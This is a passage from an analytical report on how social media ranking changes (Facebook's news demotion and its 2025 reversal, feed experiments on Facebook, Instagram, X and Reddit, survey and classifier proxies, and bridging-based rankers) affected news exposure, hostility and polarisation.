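| June 2023 to March 2024 | 677 | 524 | 395 |
| April to December 2024 | 1,345 | 560 | 337 |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | 2,163 | 1,487 | 528 |

Between the first period and the low point of 2023–24, reactions fell by 86% for low-quality outlets, 65% for medium-quality ones and 79% for high-quality ones. The evidence that low-quality outlets lost more than the average is fairly weak (p ≈ 0.047), and the margins of error for the low and high tiers overlap widely.

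The sources disagree partly because they define quality differently. Facebook counted Fox News and CNN as high-quality publishers, while Talaga and colleagues put Fox News in their low tier and CNN in their medium one. Their low tier consists of prominent national outlets, such as HuffPost and Breitbart, whereas the outlets that Facebook's users distrusted may have included many small sites missing from a sample of 40.

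The two sources may also weight outlets differently. Talaga and colleagues give each outlet in a tier roughly equal influence. If Facebook simply added up views, the largest publishers would have dominated its result.

Facebook measured views, and Talaga and colleagues measured reactions. Where they had data on both, the correlation was 0.79, and reactions explained about 63% of the variation in views. Reactions are therefore a reasonable proxy for views, but a demotion can change that relationship. A post that reaches only an outlet's devoted followers may get more reactions per view than one that also reaches strangers. If this happened more in one tier than another, reactions would be a misleading measure of which tier lost more views.

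Timing also matters, because the internal findings concern a harsh demotion that Facebook abandoned by June 2022, while Talaga and colleagues measured the combined effect of many changes over several years. One of the two statistically clear drops in their data came around April 2022, when Facebook was testing the harsh demotion. They link this drop to the wider rollout that Facebook announced in May and July, but the unannounced tests may have contributed. Timing alone doesn't resolve the conflict, though, because low-quality outlets still lost more (49%) than high-quality ones (32%) between the second and third periods in the table.

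However, the choice of end date can change which outlets appear to have lost the most. From April to December 2024, reactions to high-quality outlets were 82% below their level around the 2020 election, compared with 73% for low-quality outlets. A study ending then would have found that high-quality outlets lost the most, as Facebook's researchers did.

If Facebook compared users with and without the harsh demotion over the same weeks, its result is better evidence of cause than a before-and-after comparison of reactions. But outsiders can't check Facebook's result, whereas Talaga and colleagues have published their data and code.

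Both sources support the conclusion that Facebook made news much less visible, including news from reliable outlets. It is unclear which outlets lost more, and both accounts could be right about different outlets at different times. Any improvement in the mix of news was probably temporary. If each quality tier had published one typical post, the low-quality post's share of reactions would have been 59% around the 2020 election, 42% at its lowest and 60% by late 2024.

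Neither source measured everything users saw in place of the news, so they can't show whether the whole feed became more or less accurate, or whether people ended up knowing less. Talaga and colleagues leave effects on users and society to future research.

### The reversal in January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop demoting political content and relax its moderation rules. Meta says in *Our Approach to Political Content* that it will treat such posts more like any others and may recommend them from accounts that people don't follow. Facebook's setting for political content, introduced in September 2024, first let people choose to see more than the default, but by May 2025 the option was to see less.

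Reactions to news then partly recovered. A typical post received 633 reactions between April and December 2024 and 1,193 in the following two months. This was an 88% increase, but still only half the level of the 2020 election period.

Only the increase for medium-quality outlets, to about 2.7 times the previous level, is statistically clear. The increases of 61% for low-quality outlets and 57% for high-quality ones could each be due to chance, although Talaga and colleagues stress the gain for low-quality news. Reactions to low-quality outlets had already doubled in the period from April to December 2024, before the reversal and with an election approaching.

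The gap between the tiers nevertheless ended up wider than before the demotion. A typical low-quality post received 2.6 times as many reactions as a high-quality one around the 2020 election. The ratio fell to 1.7 at the low point and reached 4.1 in early 2025.

It is too early to attribute this to the reversal. The change is estimated to have begun in early December, though the uncertainty range includes the January announcement. The data end five weeks after the announcement, and those weeks include Donald Trump's inauguration, when political news would have attracted more reactions under almost any ranking.

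### Experiments during the 2020 election

An experiment that assigns feeds at random avoids many of these difficulties, because elections and other events affect both groups. Meta and a team of academics ran several such experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. They recruited US adults through a notice at the top of their feeds and surveyed each participant up to five times. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta couldn't block publication.

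In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some users to a chronological feed for three months. Their samples included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

Participants were unusually heavy users. Those who kept the usual feed spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average US user, and even those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, as CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* reports. (CSMaP is New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics.)

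The chronological feed changed what people saw as well as how long they stayed. Political content rose by about 15% on Facebook, and content from untrustworthy sources rose on both platforms. But Facebook users also saw less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Uncivil content may have fallen because the feed no longer favoured posts that people were likely to argue about.

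The 70% rise on Facebook is in the untrustworthy share of the feed, and people were also spending about a fifth less time there. If they also viewed a fifth fewer posts, each person saw only about a third more untrustworthy posts.

Facebook also changed its usual feed in November 2020, ranking trusted news outlets higher in the name of "news ecosystem quality". Talaga and colleagues cite a study by Bandy and Diakopoulos of browsing by 1.3 million US desktop users, which found that daily visits to low-quality publishers fell after the change, but traffic to their websites hardly changed from month to month. If the comparison group's feeds included this boost, they would have differed more from the chronological feeds than in an ordinary month.

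The researchers had also predicted that chronological feeds would reduce political participation, as Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* describes. They found no significant difference in whether people said they had signed petitions, attended rallies or voted.

In an experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users, the same team removed reshared posts from feeds for three months (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions*). Participants without reshares saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They clicked on less partisan news, and they clicked and reacted less overall. They also knew less about the news at the end.

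This loss of knowledge would be a harmful side effect for a platform that removed reshares to limit misinformation. Reshares had evidently brought people reliable as well as unreliable news, and the posts that replaced them didn't make up for the lost reliable news. Guess and colleagues are less certain how far the result applies to Facebook users in general.

The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues gives the most detailed picture of what replaces demoted content. It ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 with 23,377 Facebook users. In the treatment group, the researchers demoted every post from friends, pages and groups that shared the participant's political leaning, whether or not the post was political. Like-minded sources accounted for 36.2% of views in that group, compared with 53.7% in the comparison group.

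When like-minded sources were demoted in Facebook feeds, about three-fifths of the share they lost went to sources with no clear leaning and the rest to sources from the other side. The share of neutral sources was 35.9% with the demotion and 25.6% without it, while the share of opposing sources was 27.9% and 20.7%. This makes sense because a Facebook feed at that time consisted largely of posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow, and few people follow many political opponents.

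When posts from like-minded sources were demoted, posts from other sources made up for about three-quarters of the drop. The average participant with the usual feed saw 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources. With the demotion, the average was 255 posts, 92 of them from like-minded sources. That is 51 fewer posts from like-minded sources and 39 more from everyone else. The time people spent on Facebook didn't change significantly.

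The side effects were mostly welcome. Uncivil posts made up 2.81% of views instead of 3.15%, and posts from sources that Facebook had repeatedly caught spreading misinformation made up 0.55% instead of 0.76%. There was slightly less political content and slightly more news.

Incivility fell by 0.34 percentage points when about 17.5% of the feed was replaced. By the displacement formula, the neutral and opposing posts that moved up were uncivil about 1.9 percentage points less often than the like-minded posts they replaced (0.34 ÷ 0.175). This difference is why reducing like-minded content reduced incivility in these users' feeds. Where the other side's posts are less civil than like-minded ones, the same demotion could increase incivility.

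Demotion can also lead people to look elsewhere for the content they have lost, which would move their exposure to it without reducing it. Nyhan and colleagues found no detectable change in how much participants said they used like-minded outlets outside Facebook. But participants engaged more readily with the like-minded posts that still reached them, and less readily with posts from the other side.

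None of these three experiments detected a change in affective polarisation. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any of their eight main measures of attitudes, including belief in false claims. They suggest this is partly because politics and news are a small part of what people see on Facebook, and Facebook is a small part of the information they receive. Attitudes may also be hard to shift during a heated election.

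Removing political advertisements had even less effect. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* describes an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, some of whom saw no political ads for the six weeks before the vote. This didn't detectably change their political knowledge, polarisation or turnout, whereas removing reshares measurably left people less informed.

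These experiments lasted no more than three months and changed the feeds of only a small fraction of users, so publishers had no reason to alter what they posted. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the experiments therefore can't capture any effect that ranking has on people's attitudes by changing what others produce. If Facebook removed reshares for everyone, news organisations might find other ways to reach readers, which could reduce the loss of knowledge, or they might leave the platform, which could increase it.

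### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments all started with people who were used to an algorithmic feed. In a 2023 experiment on X, published in *Nature*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active users in the United States to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Some participants had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment and others the chronological one, so the researchers could compare switching the algorithm on with switching it off.

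Switching it on increased engagement and made people's opinions more conservative on some subjects, including policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching it off had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly altered affective polarisation, which is consistent with the results on Facebook and Instagram.

The content of the feeds suggests an explanation. X's algorithm showed more conservative posts and fewer posts from traditional news media than the chronological feed did. People who saw the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, and still followed them after the algorithm was turned off. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so the activists' posts kept appearing.

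This could be one reason the Meta experiments found no change in attitudes after removing the algorithm, since participants had already built their lists of friends and pages while using it. The evidence is indirect, because X in 2023 and Facebook in 2020 ranked posts differently and had different users. Even so, a null result from switching a ranking off can't show that the ranking never had an effect.

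## Surveys, quality scores and classifiers as stand-ins for the goal

A post's topic proved a poor proxy for whether it annoyed Facebook's users. To promote satisfying, accurate or civil posts more precisely than by topic, a platform needs to score every candidate post for that quality. It can get these scores by surveying users, rating posts or their publishers, or training a classifier on examples that people have labelled. All of these scores are incomplete stand-ins for the goal.

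### From a few answers to a score for every post

Platforms attach questions such as Facebook's "worth your time" to a small random sample of recommendations. A model then predicts how everyone else would answer, and the ranking uses those predictions. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used surveys. One advantage of random surveys is that they can also reach people who watch quietly, whereas most clicks and comments come from a small share of users.

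The predictions are weak, however. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation in answers. If the relationship is linear, posts whose predictions are two standard deviations above the mean will get answers that average only 0.4 standard deviations above the mean. Such predictions may improve a feed over hundreds of posts, but they still rank many individual posts too high or too low.

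Weak predictions can also favour some subjects over others. Several platforms found that the same model's accuracy varied between kinds of content, such as cats and politics. A well-calibrated model gives predictions close to the average when it has little useful information. Posts whose appeal is easy to predict may then take most of the top places in the ranking, even if users value other posts just as much.

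People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. Suppose half of a platform's users are heavy users and half are light users. Both groups see the same number of surveys, but heavy users answer 10% of them and light users answer 2%. If 80% of heavy users and 40% of light users like a certain type of video, 60% of all users like it, but about 73% of the survey answers will be positive. A model trained on those answers will lean towards the tastes of heavy users.

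*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) describes how researchers at Meta corrected for this in a survey of video viewers in 18 countries. They estimated how likely different kinds of user were to respond, based on characteristics such as age, region, time on the platform and past activity, and gave more weight to answers from those less likely to respond. In the invented example, counting each light user's answer five times would restore the true average of 60%. But the correction covers only the characteristics in the model. If people in a good mood are more likely to answer, whatever their age or activity, the weighted results will still be too favourable.

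### How the wording changes what the feed promotes

Small differences in a survey question can change which posts rank higher. Workshop participants often got significantly different results when they asked whether a post angered the user than when they asked whether it would anger people in general. They also found that "worth your time" was an easy standard to meet. Most answers on a five-point scale were four or five, which made it hard to tell good posts from very good ones. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly favourable options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

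Some platforms tested different wordings to find survey questions whose answers agreed with their existing quality measures. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can use an innocuous question to justify a more controversial demotion. If a team picked a question because its answers correlated with measures of misinformation, a later fall in misinformation would be the purpose of the change rather than a side effect.

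In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, which cut views of misinformation by 12%. Whether this counts as a side effect is less clear here. It would be a welcome one if the team wanted only to make the feed more worthwhile. The result suggests that political posts predicted to be worth people's time were less likely to be false than the posts they replaced.

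Platforms can also learn from controls that users can press at any time, such as "not interested". On most platforms, at most a few per cent of users change ranking settings, apart from choosing whom to follow. On Facebook, people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Some users report or hide posts to make a rival less visible to others, so some platforms cap the influence of these signals.

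Negative feedback is still informative. In 2022 Facebook trained a model to predict dislikes from light signals such as closing a post, and added the model to its ranking. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, ratings for helping people understand political issues rose by 3.9%, and the prevalence of what Facebook called viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

### Asking people whether they will come back

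Bakhshi and colleagues wanted a survey that would predict retention. Their question asks how likely the viewer is to return to the platform for more posts like the one just shown. They collected 63,708 answers between December 2024 and January 2025. They compared these with answers to two other questions, which asked whether a video was worth the viewer's time and how well it matched the viewer's interests.

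The researchers first tested whether each answer improved a model that predicted who would return the next day. The model already used each user's activity on the current day and over the previous four weeks. Adding the answer about returning raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%, and from 73% to 76% among users with little recorded history. People's average answers to all three questions were fairly closely related, but the other two made no significant difference to the predictions, which suggests that a video can be worth someone's time without making them more likely to come back.

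A ranker can't ask everyone about every video, so the team trained a second model to predict the answers. If p is the predicted probability that a viewer intends to return for similar videos, the new score is:

- old score + α, if p is above 0.76
- old score − β × (0.38 − p), if p is below 0.38
- the old score, if p lies between the two

The constants α and β set the strength of the boost and the demotion. The team chose the upper threshold so that 80% of positive predictions would be correct, and the lower one so that 60% of negative predictions would be correct. Up to 40% of demotions could therefore be mistaken, and the creators of those videos would lose exposure.

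A 14-day experiment produced these results:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.03% |
| Like rate | +0.17% |
| Skip rate | −0.19% |
| Reported content | −1.36% |
| Negative feedback | −1.53% |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% |

Bakhshi and colleagues also describe these changes as percentage points, but sessions per user is a count, so they are more likely ordinary percentages. If so, the gain in retention was tiny, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004% to 0.056%. Complaints fell by much more than the outcome the question was designed to improve rose. Part of that fall may be because the model uses signs of negative feedback to make its predictions.

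The published table lists only statistically significant changes, so it doesn't show which other outcomes the team checked. The researchers also acknowledge that two weeks is too short to establish a lasting benefit. The question doesn't measure whether returning is good for the person. Somebody who watches compulsively could honestly answer "very likely", and the ranker would then promote similar content.

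The survey answers about returning were useful because they shared little information with any single kind of engagement. But the model that fills in missing answers relies partly on predicted engagement. It is likely to be worst at predicting the part of an opinion that behaviour doesn't reveal, so much of the survey's value may be lost when the model extends it to everyone.

### A timeline built from what users said they wanted

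*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compares engagement ranking with stated preferences, meaning what users say they want when asked. In February 2023 Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in one combined set. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and political leaning, described how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

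The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological timeline, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Participants liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). Engagement was therefore a particularly poor stand-in for these users' preferences about political tweets.

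The researchers then ranked each participant's roughly twenty tweets by their answers. A tweet scored 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and the ten highest-scoring tweets formed a new timeline, with ties broken at random. This timeline was a simulation that nobody used as a feed.

In the supplement to the study by Milli and colleagues, a second simulated timeline also took half a point off any tweet that expressed hostility towards the author's political opponents. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, relative to the chronological timeline:

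| Outcome | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference, hostile tweets lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility towards opponents | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |

Ranking by stated preference removed most of the anger and hostility that engagement ranking had added, but left slightly more than the chronological timeline had. Readers also reported feeling happier, which is a welcome side effect if the platform aimed only to show people what they asked for.

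The researchers were worried about one side effect, a tilt towards the reader's own political side. The first stated-preference timeline had a larger share of political tweets from the reader's side, and a smaller share from the other side, than the engagement and chronological timelines. It was less hostile than the engagement timeline mainly because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's side. Attacks on the opposing side made up 33% of its political tweets, compared with 34% under engagement ranking. Participants' feelings about either side didn't differ significantly between the stated-preference and engagement timelines.

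A stated preference reflects what the reader wants, but not how a tweet affects the people it insults. Participants in Milli and colleagues' study objected to attacks on their own political side but were more tolerant of attacks on the other. Milli and colleagues contrast this with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, and suggest that people may favour their political side partly by deliberate choice. If so, asking people to reflect before answering won't remove the bias.

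Subtracting half a point from the scores of hostile tweets reduced attacks on the reader's opponents to 17% of political tweets, about half the previous share. The penalty was too small to move a wanted tweet below one the reader was indifferent to, so it only reordered tweets with the same answer and did not reduce satisfaction with the timeline. There were many such ties because readers had only three possible answers for twenty tweets. A production ranker's finely graded predictions would have few exact ties, so it would probably have to give up some predicted satisfaction to pursue a second goal.

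The simulation differs from a real feed in other ways. It used people's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to rely on predictions that may correlate with those answers at only about 0.2. Both the reduction in hostility and the tilt towards the reader's side could therefore be smaller in practice. The engagement algorithm had also already chosen about half of the tweets in the pool. Civil tweets from the other side may have been rare in such a small pool, and a platform with thousands of candidates might find more that users would welcome. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. A single snapshot also can't show how authors would respond if the ranking changed for everyone.

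### Asking about values instead of posts

A platform could also ask people once about their general values and compare the answers with the feed. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) did this with 715 US users of X in September and October 2024. They used a list of 19 basic values from psychology, including caring, tradition and the preservation of nature, and had a language model identify which of these each post expressed.

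The values expressed in posts from accounts people followed correlated with their own, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But the correlation between people's values and those that X's algorithm made more prominent was −0.15. It was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though it was slightly positive for Republicans in a replication.

Reposts reflected people's own values better than replies did. The correlation for reposts was 0.41 among Democrats and 0.28 among Republicans, compared with −0.07 and 0.06 for replies. People often reply to disagree, yet in 2023 X weighted replies far more heavily than likes. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats reply to posts they object to and then get more of them.

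The explanation is plausible but untested. The data on personal engagement came from only 149 people, and the study didn't change the reply weight to see what would happen. The study does suggest that a platform can sometimes get closer to users' stated values by reweighting behaviour it already records, without a new survey. But even if a feed matched those values perfectly, showing people more of what they already value might not be good for them or for anyone else.

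### Quality scores and retention

A quality score applies to an item or its source and is the same for every viewer. Google pays raters to judge search results against written guidelines. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. Facebook has scored websites by their traffic and their position in the web's network of links. Scores like Facebook's can be calculated without reading an article, but they leave out much of what makes an article good. A new local newspaper with careful reporting would still score low, because it has little traffic and few links.

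The source of a post can reveal problems that its content doesn't. In 2019 Facebook found that administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mainly copied material that had already attracted high engagement. A classifier that used only the content of the posts might not have flagged them.

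Practitioners at the workshop generally believed that many quality signals increase long-term retention. Cunningham and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment in which Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms. After a month, this group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. Removing the terms for clickbait and for pages crammed with ads had the largest effect.

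A one- or two-week test would therefore have made these quality terms look counterproductive. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time followed the same pattern over a shorter period, falling at first and later recovering. The Facebook result is for several terms combined, though, so it doesn't show that every quality score helps retention.

There is less evidence for surveys. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but other models did not. In 2024, the workshop's participants knew of no clear public evidence. The experiment by Bakhshi and colleagues has since provided some, but only for two weeks.

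Improving people's answers about individual posts may not improve their general well-being. Facebook's 2018 shift towards "meaningful social interactions" increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. But a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had stayed on the old one for six months. Ranking changes typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations, which is too little for most experiments to detect.

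### What classifiers get wrong, and for whom

To build a classifier for something like toxicity, people label a set of posts, and a model learns which features go with each label. It then scores millions of posts that nobody has checked. The labels often don't account for who is speaking to whom, even though words that would be an insult from a stranger can be a joke between friends.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that models trained on widely used collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. The human labels were part of the problem, since annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect. A platform that used such a model to rank for civility would show many harmless posts by Black users to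 fewer people. The average civility score of its feed would still rise, so the platform's own measure of success would not reveal the error.

Large language models can now label posts without a purpose-built classifier. Milli and colleagues repeated their analysis with labels from GPT-4 and reached broadly the same conclusions as with readers' judgements, but GPT-4 was given only the text, not the pictures or linked pages. Agreement on averages is weak evidence that a model works equally well for every dialect or group. A single toxicity score for all readers also doesn't account for disagreement between them. Epstein and colleagues trained their language model on human labels and adjusted for disagreement about which values a post expresses.

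Some harms are hard to recognise from posts. Cunningham and colleagues note that whether a message feels like harassment can depend on the relationship between the people involved. In a 2020 experiment, Instagram found that recent changes had not made bullying less common, but that users reported less severe bullying. A classifier that only counted incidents would have missed the improvement.

In December 2019 the German news site Netzpolitik reported that TikTok had tried to prevent bullying by telling moderators to limit the reach of people they thought vulnerable to it, including users with disabilities. TikTok said the policy had been temporary and acknowledged that it was the wrong approach. Fewer views may well mean fewer insults, so the policy could have succeeded by that measure even though it reduced the audience of the people it was meant to protect and not that of the bullies.

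Classifiers and publisher scores can also affect political groups unequally. In November 2016 Gizmodo reported, citing unnamed sources, that Facebook had shelved a feed update meant to reduce hoax news because it would have affected right-wing sites more than others. Facebook denied that it had withheld any change because of its effect on a political party.

A classifier can demote a larger share of one side's stories than the other's without being biased. If 6% of one side's stories and 2% of the other's were hoaxes, a perfect classifier would demote three times as large a share of the first side's stories. A classifier that often mistook the first side's true stories for hoaxes could produce the same ratio. To tell which was happening, a platform would need to check a sample of stories by hand and compare how often the classifier demoted true ones from each side.

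## Ranking to reduce political hostility

Showing users more posts from the other political side has had mixed results in making them less hostile to their opponents, so recent experiments mostly promote or demote posts according to how people discuss politics in them. The largest of these experiments slightly reduced hostility, but it also made the platforms slightly less pleasant to use.

### From opposing views to bridging content

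*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known warning about showing people opposing political views. The researchers surveyed Democrats and Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week, then offered some of them money to follow an automated account for a month. The account shared messages from the opposing side's politicians, commentators and media. Some participants became more partisan.

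In an experiment by Levy (2021), by contrast, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about one point on a 100-point scale when they subscribed to news organisations from the other political side. The results may differ partly because Bail and colleagues asked about policies and Levy asked about feelings. Messages from rival politicians may also irritate people more than news reports do.

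These results, and the lack of a detectable effect when Facebook demoted like-minded sources, suggest that a post's political side poorly predicts whether it will make readers more hostile. Newer rankings therefore use a post's content and wording. The best-known approach is bridging-based ranking. One version promotes content that people on both sides approve of, as Community Notes does on X and as Meta has done when ranking comments. Another uses a classifier to promote posts whose wording shows traits such as curiosity or compassion.

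Other rankings demote toxic posts, add news from credible outlets, or show posts that break stereotypes, such as a conservative's praise for a Democratic politician. The last approach is based on evidence that people think their political opponents are more extreme, and more alike, than they are.

### Demoting hostile posts on X

In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested demotion on X without the company's help, using a browser extension that rearranged the feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. They described the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and the study appeared in *Science* in 2025.

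A language model checked every political post for eight traits, including contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these traits counted as hostile and made up about 11% of what participants normally saw. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then demoted hostile posts for some people for a week. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts at random positions in other people's feeds.

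Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with control groups, ratings were 2.1 points warmer after the demotion and 2.5 points colder after the additions. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 points for the demotion. But the two experiments had separate control groups, so it is reassuring that they found effects of similar size in opposite directions.

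As a side effect, people shown fewer hostile posts also rated their anger about 5 points lower and their sadness about 4 points lower, out of 100, when asked while scrolling. These differences were no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment.

It is less clear whether demoting hostile posts reduced engagement. In the 2024 version of the study, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time spent, reposts or likes. According to ScienceBlog's account of the published version, people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but engaged with the posts they saw at slightly higher rates. The 2024 finding is therefore not reliable evidence that demotion leaves engagement unchanged.

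The experiment also can't show whether the warmer feelings lasted, because the final survey came a day after the experiment ended. It excluded about a quarter of applicants because their feeds contained very little politics, so the average effect across all X users would probably be smaller.

### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own. The experiment ran on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025 and included 9,386 US adults. Three of the rankings came from a contest with $60,000 in prize money (Prosocial Ranking Challenge, *Frequently Asked Questions*). The research team chose the other two, which both used Perspective, a comment-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw helped pay for testing these two rankings.

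The five rankings, or rankers, worked as follows:

- **Uprank Bridging** sorted posts and comments by how strongly they showed six traits: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also lowered the scores of posts and comments with traits such as insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts about political and social issues with posts on such issues that a language model expected both the average Republican and the average Democrat to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
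- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that broke political stereotypes.
- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 credible news outlets, matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of the feed.

When a participant opened one of the three sites on a computer, the extension fetched the first few dozen posts and sent them to the team's server. The server applied the participant's assigned ranker and returned the new feed. The control group's posts went through the same server, with the same delay, and came back in their original order.

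The ranker that both promoted and demoted posts used this value model:

score = average of the bridging traits − ½ × average of the manipulative traits − ½ × average of the toxic traits

The manipulative traits were fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined score for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation (language that treats people as inferior or as outsiders). The formula has no term for predicted engagement, so engagement no longer affected the order of posts, though it still influenced which posts the platform sent to the server. The average post moved by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places out of 50 on X.

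Some of the classifiers were poor proxies. The team dropped a seventh bridging trait, nuance, because its classifier mostly responded to comment length. It also dropped profanity from the negative traits because that classifier often flagged constructive posts. Nobody systematically checked the language model's predictions of what both parties would like.

### Less hostility and a slightly worse experience

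Affective polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five rankers. The measure combined how much more warmly people felt towards their own party's voters than towards the other party's, and how much more comfortable they were having friends from their own side. The gap in warmth shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

Stray and colleagues point out that this would undo about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. It is also less than 4% of the average gap of about 40 points.

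The results differ considerably between rankers. The table shows changes relative to the control group, in standard deviations for the survey results and in minutes per day for time spent. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarisation | User experience | Facebook time | Reddit time | X time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
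| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |

People felt slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own. The two changes were about the same size, and neither is statistically significant by itself. If the aim is for people to dislike their opponents less, the cooling towards their own party is a side effect, but it is easy to miss because it registers as progress on the polarisation index.

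As a side effect, trust in other people in general rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The experiment found no significant change in well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

User experience got worse by 0.038 standard deviations on average. The survey asked whether, on each platform, people had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them badly or that they thought was bad for the world. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes.

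Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, that posts which contradict people's preconceptions can be unpleasant, and that the two rankers may have removed political posts that users valued. The last explanation doesn't fit well, because Add News pushed other posts down but removed none. Diverse Approval replaced political posts much as Challenging Stereotypes did, and also took the new ones from accounts that users might not follow, but it barely affected the experience. The replacement posts more likely explain the difference, since Diverse Approval chose them for their appeal to both sides, whereas Challenging Stereotypes chose them to surprise people.

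Add News also did not improve people's knowledge of the news. The estimated effect was slightly negative, at −0.089 standard deviations, and the margin of error allows for a gain of at most about 0.04. The test may have been too narrow to detect what people had learned. In each survey, participants judged the truth of five headlines based on major stories that they could have heard about anywhere.

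With the five rankers pooled, news knowledge fell by 0.15 standard deviations among participants who were not Democrats, while Democrats showed no significant change. This could be a serious side effect, but it is one of many subgroup results, some of which will look significant by chance. Another experiment would need to find the same effect before anyone relied on it.

### The claim about engagement

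The team announced the results in a post called *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. It reported that time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (about 7%) and 0.2 minutes on Reddit (about 11%), but rose by 0.32 minutes on X (about 11%). Participants used each of these sites on their computers for only a few minutes a day on average.

The figures almost exactly match the combined result for the two bridging rankers, although they are reported as an average of all five rankers. A simple average of the five separate estimates is −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X.

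The statistical method probably explains this. It compares people who, on a given date, had been in the treatment period for the same number of days. For most of the control group, that count began in early September, when the two bridging rankers started. The other three rankers started about a month later, so most of their users had no matching control users and hardly affected the combined figure. The survey results don't have this problem because the analysis compared everyone across the same three surveys.

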